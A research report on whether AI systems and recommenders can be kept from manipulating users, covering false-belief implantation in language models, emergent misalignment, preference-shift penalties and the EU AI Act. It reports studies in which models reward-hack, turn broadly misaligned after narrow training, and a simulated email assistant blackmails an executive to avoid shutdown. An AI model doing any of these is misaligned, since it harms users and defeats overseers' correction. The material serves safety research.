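Wang and colleagues wanted to build research models with chosen beliefs, overwrite dangerous knowledge and set traps for misaligned models. They also suggest giving a misaligned model false beliefs about its own situation, such as how closely a laboratory monitors it. A false belief about its influence on users would also be a belief about its own situation.

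Under one loose definition, a model believes a fact if it behaves consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. A model can therefore pass one test of belief and fail another.

### Which facts take hold

Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and three other models. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by how plausible they were to begin with:

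| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually believed |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually believed |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually believed |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned under scrutiny |

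In the hardest test Wang and colleagues used, the model reads descriptions of the true world and the false one, then reasons about which is more likely. Scores fell steadily as the facts became less plausible. After training on the gravity documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem but rejected the law when it was given both descriptions.

Belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious facts benefited from more. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents for one egregious fact from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the amount of training the same, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted the results fairly well, so a designer can estimate the chance of success in advance.

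### Related questions, challenges and longer reasoning

A model that had only memorised a sentence would repeat it when asked and ignore it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the cake model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually applied their implanted facts in such tasks. One model trained on a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

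Stating the false fact in a model's instructions also changed its answers to indirect questions, but the effect often disappeared when someone challenged the model. The fine-tuned models' beliefs were much harder to change. Most models kept their beliefs, except some of the egregiously false ones, when told that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept them through four turns of debate with another language model, and sometimes tried to persuade it.

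Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted 450°F. Models changed position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that reasoning training may not yet reward models for questioning their own beliefs. If so, future training could weaken this result.

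Training one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning didn't protect them from the method either. They later accepted the false facts just as readily. A notice at the top of every document saying that it was false reduced belief only in the egregious facts. Training on conversations with an instruction to pretend did prevent belief, perhaps because the model learned to play a part.

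Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller models in the same family. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method, but GPT-4.1, the most capable family tested, is now well behind the newest models.

### What probes find inside the model

A model could also act as if a fact were true while representing it as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers meant to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. The probes mostly classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious falsehoods.

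They then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. This time they trained probes specifically to detect the implanted falsehoods and tested each probe on a subject excluded from its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events.

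Being able to detect an implanted belief doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have detected whether a claim was normal or hypothetical. The surprised wording also gave auditors an easy test, since a model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often named the implanted fact. A capable model might be able to use such clues to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

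### One model that accepts many false facts

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for each set of false facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes training a single model on documents about many facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in a marked part of the prompt. The researchers then put new false facts in that part of the prompt and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

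The belief was still weaker than one implanted by a separate training run. The model stuck to a false fact through two rounds of pushback in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on simple facts without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to see which words the model's activations pointed towards. In the original model, false facts brought up words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". After training, they brought up such words hardly more than true facts did. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt improved its scores further, but they note that this may only have taught the model not to disclose its source.

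### The belief that answers do not affect users

These experiments mostly implanted facts about things like cakes, physics and news events. What follows about the belief "my answers do not affect users" is therefore an inference. Much depends on how the designer words it:

| Version of the belief | Closest kind of false fact | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| My answers have no effect on users | Egregious error | Most of what the model has read about teaching, advice and advertising |
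| Talking to chatbots does not change people's lasting preferences | Subtle technical error | Research on persuasion |
| Nobody reads the answers that this service produces | Event after the training data ends | Any reply from a user |

The broad version would probably be fragile, because its training documents would have to describe a world where people keep asking chatbots for help even though the answers never make any difference. The version about preferences is more promising and closer to what Farquhar and colleagues want to protect. A model could hold this belief and still expect a user to catch the train it recommends. The version about unread answers is plausible at first, but a user can refute it within one conversation by writing "thanks, I took your advice". A recommender that keeps learning can discover its influence from the same kind of evidence.

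Researchers could adapt the tests by Slocum and colleagues to check whether a model holds the broad version of the belief. They could ask it how many more umbrellas a company would sell if a chatbot with a million users recommended its brand. A model that held the belief should answer roughly zero, and should advise a health ministry not to run a campaign through chatbots. Researchers could then pose as a user who had left their job because of the model's advice, and see whether the model abandoned the belief. Probes could provide further evidence, though they would be hard to interpret.

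None of these tests would show that the model had stopped manipulating people. To test that, researchers would have to compare the original and fine-tuned models in a setting where manipulation is rewarded, such as the booking task that Williams and colleagues used. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but didn't use it in tasks. Leaving out the tag and the ordinary web pages made the fact more available, but including them helps keep it out of unrelated conversations. A designer who wants the model to act on the belief that it has no influence may therefore get a model that also keeps telling people it has none.

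Sutradhar and Roger provide the closest evidence on beliefs about a model's own situation. In a simulated office, an email assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers told a trained version of Qwen3.6-27B that the mailbox was a live company account, so its emails would have real effects. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without this information, which is not a clear difference. The researchers don't claim that the model believed what they told it, so the result is better evidence of how hard such beliefs are to implant than of how they would affect the model's behavior.

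A partial belief might still be useful. Wang and colleagues note that making a model less certain can be enough when the false belief is about deployment. Suppose a model gains 10 points if it changes a user's mind but loses 1 point whenever it tries. It has a reason to try only if it thinks the chance of success is above 10%. If it loses nothing by trying, any chance above zero is enough.

Even if a model firmly believed that it had no influence on users, the belief would affect only the manipulation that the model chooses because it expects to influence someone. Training on users' ratings, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, can reward flattery whether or not the model predicts its effect on users. A model could therefore learn to flatter while sincerely saying that its answers change nobody.

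### Whether the belief would spread to other behaviour

Some spread to other behavior would follow from the belief itself. A chatbot warns someone not to mix two medicines because the warning may change what they take. If it believed that its answers had no effect, it would have no such reason to give the warning or to check that its advice was correct. The narrower belief that it doesn't change users' lasting preferences would do less damage, because the model would still expect people to act on what it tells them.

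Training can also change behaviour that is logically unrelated to the implanted fact. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including a made-up mineral called orrenite. The original model gave invented things an average 0.8% chance of being real. After fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact, the average rose to 34%. Confidence in real things hardly changed, so the models had become more credulous in general. The version trained on many facts gave invented things a 12% chance.

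The evidence on whether this training harms general ability is mixed. Sutradhar and Roger found no loss on three standard tests, while Højmark and Scheurer saw some decline in the models they checked. One of their models, gpt-oss-120b, also ended between 2% and 10% of its answers in gibberish. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on narrow material, including false facts, changes a model's activations even on the first few words of random text. An automated investigator with access to these changes was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only question the model.

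The most worrying evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Other narrow data can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

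One explanation is that a model treats its training text as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Bad advice about money suggests a careless or malicious author, and the model then writes like that author on every subject. Another is that the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. The persona study supports the first explanation. It identified directions in Qwen2.5-14B's activations that seemed to represent such an author. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing them only from the weight updates left it at 26.6%.

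*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed, and warns that measured rates depend heavily on who judges the answers and where they set the threshold. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect is broad but uneven, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

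If the first explanation is right, documents about a chatbot with no influence could be harmful if they suggested a character who doesn't care what happens to users, but they need not contain any bad behaviour. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on false information about dangerous subjects otherwise kept their abilities and safe behaviour. These results suggest that severe misalignment is less likely after training on such documents than after training on insecure code, though they don't rule out the general credulity that Sutradhar and Roger measured.

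Training documents that describe the model itself can also affect its behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for reward but included no examples of it. The model cheated more or less depending on what the documents said. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training models on documents about their intended values affected which values they learned from identical later training. A designer might therefore train a chatbot on documents that describe it as having no influence on users but still taking great care over its answers.

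However, such documents may not be enough to control what later training teaches. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. According to the paper's full title, this did not protect the model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

To find out how much of any damage came from a model's false belief that it doesn't influence users, a designer could train a second model on an equal number of documents that truthfully say chatbots influence people. Problems in both models would probably come from the training method, while problems in only the first would probably come from the false belief or from the way that model's training documents described the chatbot.

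## Recommenders that predict their influence and are penalised for it

All the designs so far keep some part of a system from taking account of its influence on people. The opposite approach is to learn an accurate model of that influence and lower the recommender's score for exploiting it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a company releases a new recommender. The designers forecast how the recommender would change users' preferences, measure how far those changes differ from changes they trust, and train it to keep the changes it causes close to the trusted ones.

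### Forecasting the effect of a new recommender

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the forecast starts from records of what users saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ, and the item the user chooses as a list *x*ₜ of the same length. Engagement is the dot product *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ, which is high when the item matches the preferences. They assume the designers know the *choice model*, the rule that uses a user's preferences to calculate the chance that the user will pick each item on offer.

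A neural network reads a user's history *h* and returns probabilities for the user's next preferences. The choice model turns these into probabilities for the next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, h) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\, P(u \mid h),$$

where *s*ₜ₊₁ is the set of items on offer. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices that users really made. The network never sees anyone's preferences, but to predict choices well it has to track how preferences respond to what people have seen.

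To forecast a new recommender's effect, the designers have it pick a set of items, then they simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. Many simulated histories together show how the preferences of a whole population would change. The new recommender will produce histories unlike those in the records, so the forecast is more reliable if the records come from many different recommenders.

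Another problem is that earlier recommenders have already changed existing users. Carroll and colleagues describe an additional model that infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and then simulates the new recommender from that point. A predictor that assumes recommenders don't influence users can't do this.

### Choosing which changes to trust

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways preferences might develop that they consider fairly safe, and treat departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define harmful changes. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start, which they call a very crude choice because people often change their minds for good reasons. In the second, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random items, a baseline that path-specific objectives can also use. Ideally, the baseline would show how someone's preferences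 develop when they can look at everything available and decide for themselves. No such data exist, but random selection at least prevents the recommender from choosing what the user sees.

The distance from a safe course is the extra engagement that the recommender gets because preferences have left that course:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right].$$

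Subtracting part of this distance from the recommender's engagement is equivalent to scoring the same items several times, using the user's actual preferences and the safe ones, and adding up the scores.

In the news recommender example from the start of this report, the effect of the penalty depends heavily on the baseline and the weights. Calm readers click five times on measured articles and three times on inflammatory ones, while agitated readers click six times on measured articles and nine times on inflammatory ones. Suppose the reader starts calm and random articles would leave half of all readers agitated.

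| Mood used for the score | Measured articles | Inflammatory articles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mood | 5 | 9 |
| Original mood | 5 | 3 |
| Mood after random articles | 5.5 | 6 |
| Total | 15.5 | 18 |

With equal weights, the recommender still shows inflammatory articles. It switches to measured ones only if the score for the original mood has more than 2.25 times the weight of each of the other scores. The penalty reduces the gain from agitating readers but does not remove the incentive, because articles still affect the score through readers' moods. The random baseline doesn't help, since random articles agitate many readers too.

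### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The simulation used a model from economics in which users drift towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy.

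The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each. It estimated preferences about as well as a method that knew the true rules for how users changed, even when its choice model was somewhat wrong. A worse choice model also made its predictions of users' choices less accurate, which a company could check without knowing anyone's preferences.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, giving all three scores equal weight. These are the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users:

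| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender changed users' preferences so much that, judged by their initial preferences, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender cut engagement by about 30%, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues consider slight but a company might not. The recommender trained to maximise total engagement over the long term had the highest total in the table, which shows that its training worked but doesn't show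 that its users were better off.

A real company would have to train and test its recommender inside the learned model of users. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, close to the model's estimate of 15.15. The unpenalised recommender, which was manipulative, scored 3.36, compared with an estimate of 7.17. The estimates therefore ranked the two correctly but overstated the manipulative recommender's score by about a factor of two.

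Carroll and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous.

### Side effects that a forecast can reveal

An accurate model of influence can reveal harm that a recommender causes even when the recommender gains nothing from causing it. In the version of the cats and pandas example where 60% of users click on a first panda, a recommender scored on users' original tastes predicts 1.38 clicks from five pandas and shows them. A model that includes influence predicts 3.0 clicks, and the designers can tell from the gap of 1.62 that tastes will change. If the posts led to political rage instead of a fondness for pandas, the designers could withdraw the recommender before anyone used it.

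However, the penalised recommender would still show the pandas, because they score higher than cats on both users' original tastes and their actual tastes, so a person has to look at the forecast and decide to intervene. The distance also misses changes that do not affect engagement, such as an article that makes readers more anxious but no more likely to click.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

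Neither baseline separates changes that people welcome from changes they would resent. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise this objection to the penalty, the recommender scored on original opinions, and path-specific objectives. They argue that any solution must account for *meta-preferences*, people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves.

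People can also want their preferences to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender scored on his present tastes gains no score by showing him a mushroom recipe. One penalised for its influence could lose points for helping him acquire the taste, even though he would welcome the change.

Most people are happy to change through learning and experience, but not to be deliberately changed by someone else without their permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as that they like 1970s musicals, and ask whether they agree.

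Asking for consent requires an accurate model of influence, because a system can't ask permission for a change it does not predict. Users would also find it tiresome to answer before every post. Someone might agree to a hundred small changes but object to their combined effect. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might get around the safeguard by changing users' meta-preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to change.

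### When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict

Even complete knowledge of someone's preferences may not settle what a system should do for them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step for reward, which has one fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, gives the person a cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state.

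In the main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally wants never to see this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he wants always to see it, even if he later stops being one. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him and 30 by doing nothing, so it converts him.

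Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives across examples like these:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob, starting in his original state | Derek |
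|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
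| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, but the system may not alter their course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All that he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy π only if every reward function rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

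$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to *R*_θ. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other can improve on for some reward function without doing worse for another. This works for someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, if they would rate either career above staying stuck whichever they ended up in. Where a person's possible selves disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

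Caution can also prevent influence that users would later welcome. Diana is scrolling through her phone on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers and protects Bob from conspiracy theories must also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Many people would want different answers in the two cases, and the designer has to supply that judgement from outside the model.

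Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Their examples prove that these failures can happen, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also did not show that every possible objective has the same problem. They are cautiously optimistic that systems could make acceptable trade-offs, since people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

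Doing nothing is also hard to define for a news feed. Researchers who measure how much platforms amplify content have compared these platforms with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations, with other recommenders and with having no platform. Each comparison would give a different estimate of the system's influence.

### What this means for designs that ignore influence

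The recommender scored on original opinions uses the initial-reward objective, and a path-specific objective with a policy baseline is close to natural shifts. These objectives and myopic reward protect the original Bob but make Derek miserable. They work when the person does not currently want the thing that would change them, but fail when the person wants something that will change them for the worse.

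This doesn't contradict the proofs that such designs remove the instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues define incentives more broadly, counting any change that every optimal policy causes compared with doing nothing. Derek's change of heart is a side effect of fulfilling his ambition, and their definition includes side effects because preferences may not be stable enough to withstand them.

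Designers who ignore influence also still have to choose whose preferences count. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his opinions, the initial-reward system will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare failing to model influence with "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a program can't discriminate by race if it has no data on race. A lender's program can still discriminate through postcodes, and without that data nobody can check whether it does.

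Designers may also be wrong about whether a system ignores its influence. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video to maximise the predicted watch time for the user's whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining the predictor behind such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually make the same choices as one that plans the whole session, even though it looks myopic because it chooses one video at a time.

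The strongest reason to avoid modelling influence is the risk of misuse. In the 2022 experiments, the researchers only had to leave out the penalty to train a manipulative recommender on the learned model of users, without any interaction with the users themselves. Carroll and colleagues address a similar worry about their theory. They reply that deliberate influence is already easy, since a company can reward a system for the outcome it wants, while avoiding unwanted influence is much harder. That is a good defence of publishing a theory, but it is less reassuring about a trained model of a company's actual users, which would let the company try out manipulative strategies without anyone noticing.

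Designers could reduce this risk by scoring the recommender on users' original preferences and giving the model of influence only to auditors, who would use it to look for side effects before release. The auditors would still have to decide which changes are bad enough to stop the release.

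## Whether it is right to build a system on a false belief

A company could stop its recommender from gaining by changing people and still be wrong to release it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one way of hiding an incentive as optimising a system with an "(inaccurate) causal model". Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the users, what the company owes them and, if the system has beliefs, what the company owes the system.

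### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes. A no-influence assumption affects some of them more than others:

| Axis | Question | Effect of a no-influence assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does training reward the system for changing people? | Hides or removes the incentive |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it had planned the change? | Usually removes the intent |
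| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | None, or makes it worse |
| Harm | Does the change leave people worse off? | None directly |

A system can manipulate people without having an incentive to change them. For example, a language model trained to imitate text can pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages, even if training doesn't reward it for the phrasing's effect on people. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, which is a good reason to remove those incentives.

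Intent is harder to judge. By one definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Consider two news recommenders. The first is scored on the clicks readers would give if they stayed calm. It foresees that inflammatory articles will agitate readers but gains nothing from this. The second is scored on actual clicks but plans as if readers always stay calm. It would gain clicks by agitating readers but does not foresee that its choice of articles will agitate them. By this definition, neither system intends to agitate readers.

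Another account of manipulation, originally about humans, requires only that the manipulator pursues an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. A recommender that pursues clicks and ignores how its articles affect readers nearly fits this account. But recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, and the second recommender's planning model leaves this risk out. The model's designers do know about the risk, so they, rather than the recommender, might be reckless.

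Covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. If a system doesn't intend to change anyone, its influence may not count as covert in the strict sense. But a reader whose interests narrow as a side effect is just as unable to consent, and gets no warning from a system that doesn't predict the effect.

Harm does not depend on intent either. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone overall if that person would have been better off without it, so even side effects can count as harm. Removing the incentive therefore prevents manipulation only on definitions that require an incentive or intent. It can also remove influence people want. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and would be useless if it had no incentive to do so.

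### An assistant advising a distressed person

Suppose someone who has lost their job and can't sleep tells a chatbot they are thinking of stopping their medication. The chatbot is scored on how many times they return over the next month. If it soothes them and invites them to keep talking, they come to depend on it and return 12 times. If it urges them to phone their doctor, they return four times. If their dependence didn't change, they would return three times after the soothing reply and still four times after the other.

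An ordinary chatbot would give the soothing reply, which scores 12, instead of recommending the doctor, which scores four. If the chatbot were scored as if the person's dependence could not change, the soothing reply would score only three, so the chatbot would recommend the doctor. In this case, the no-influence assumption protects a vulnerable person.

Now suppose the company gives the chatbot 10 points if the person sees a doctor, but takes away one point if the chatbot raises the subject, because some people dislike the advice. Urging the person to go raises the chance that they see a doctor from 20% to 60%. But the company has trained the chatbot to believe that its replies never change what people do, so it expects the chance to be 20% either way.

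| Reply | Expected score with accurate beliefs | Expected score with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Urge them to see a doctor | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |
| Do not mention a doctor | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

The chatbot with the false belief doesn't mention a doctor, even though its score rewards it for getting the person help.

The company could instead hold only the person's dependence fixed and let the chatbot count the other effects of its advice. If the company also held the person's mood fixed, a frightening message would get the same score as a gentle one that differed only in how it made the person feel, so the chatbot would gain nothing by comforting them.

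In common cases, good advice doesn't require predicting its effects, which partly supports the broad assumption. Helpline volunteers can follow a script, and developers can reward a chatbot for replies that experts approve of, as MONA does. But if the person says that their doctor has already dismissed them twice, a careful adviser has to consider how they would react to hearing the same suggestion again.

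Anthropic develops the Claude language models and describes the character it wants them to have in a document it calls a constitution. It wants Claude to "care about the consequences of its actions" and warns that Claude can repeat the same error across many conversations. A model that believed it had no influence on users would have little reason to act on either point when giving advice.

### A safeguard or wilful blindness

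Judges sometimes keep facts from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier convictions, because jurors might give them too much weight. Nobody blames the jurors for not knowing them. A company could use the same argument to defend a recommender that ignores its influence on users, since leaving out information about that influence prevents the recommender from misusing it.

This comparison works only if somebody else has the missing information. In a trial, the judge knows what the jurors haven't heard, both sides can object to the decision to withhold it, and a higher court may review that decision. A company could do something similar by having a separate team measure how the recommender changes people and letting that team withdraw the recommender. If the company assumes that posts don't affect opinions and then measures nothing, nobody has the information that the system lacks.

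In that case, the company is more like a courier who suspects what is in a suitcase and avoids opening it. Some courts treat such a courier much like one who looked. The company would also find it hard to plead ignorance, because its engineers had to recognise the influence to leave it out of the model.

The company might object that this punishes it for taking a precaution, while a rival that never thought about influence has no incriminating records. The company deserves credit for the precaution, but it still has to check whether the precaution works, especially since simulated users' preferences kept drifting when Farquhar and colleagues tested their objectives.

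Carroll and colleagues argue that discussing a system's intent does not absolve its designers of responsibility. The company that runs the system can also be responsible. Suppose a supplier sells a recommender with a frozen model of each user's original tastes, and a news site refits that model every month to its readers' clicks. Refitting can restore the system's incentive to change readers' tastes. The supplier is at fault if it never explained why the model had to stay frozen, and the news site is at fault if it knew the reason and refitted the model anyway.

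The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) divide duties similarly. Under them, providers should build in safeguards and give the system's users suitable instructions, and the organisations that deploy it should not bypass the safeguards.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques if these have "the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting how people behave. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

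Because of the words "or the effect", a company can't escape the ban just by showing that its system had no objective of changing behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended changes in behaviour. Lawmakers later extended it to the other techniques and to unintended effects.

The system must use one of the listed techniques as well as affect behaviour, and "purposefully manipulative" seems to require a purpose. The European Commission interprets this phrase broadly. Its guidelines include systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for example because they learned to from their training data, a point for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues. They exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent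 and limit any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

A recommender that changes people only as a side effect could qualify for this exemption. Hiding the incentive would probably count as one of the suitable steps, since the measures the European Commission expects from chatbot providers include safe design and technical safeguards. But a company that saw its recommender harming users and did nothing beyond hiding the incentive would have a weak defence.

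Slow changes in taste may fall outside the ban anyway, because a regulator would have to identify a decision that readers would not otherwise have made and connect it to significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban's threshold as high. The European Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

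In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised an earlier draft of the Act for protecting people's behaviour but not their preferences, because a system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. The final article still refers only to behaviour. The guidelines mention effects on values and opinions when they describe subliminal techniques, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers this test highly subjective.

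The distressed person would have a stronger case than a reader whose tastes had drifted. A chatbot that manipulated them into stopping their medication could soon cause physical harm, and regulators would take their vulnerability into account. Even where Article 5 doesn't apply, other EU laws require companies to process personal data fairly and prohibit online platforms from using manipulative interfaces.

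### What to tell users

Suppose a company says, "Our recommender does not try to change your opinions." That may be true, but many readers would conclude that the recommender doesn't change their opinions. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can manipulate people by implying something false. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane might tell you about real plane crashes.

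A more honest notice would add that the service may still change its readers, and would report how their interests have shifted since they joined. If the score depends on their original opinions, the notice should also say when the company recorded those opinions. Franklin and colleagues argue that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI system's influence. A company must measure this influence to describe it accurately.

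Disclosure may not protect everyone. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it. Asking people whether a system has changed them is also unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a service next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. But a platform that profits from attention has a reason to ignore answers that would reduce its income.

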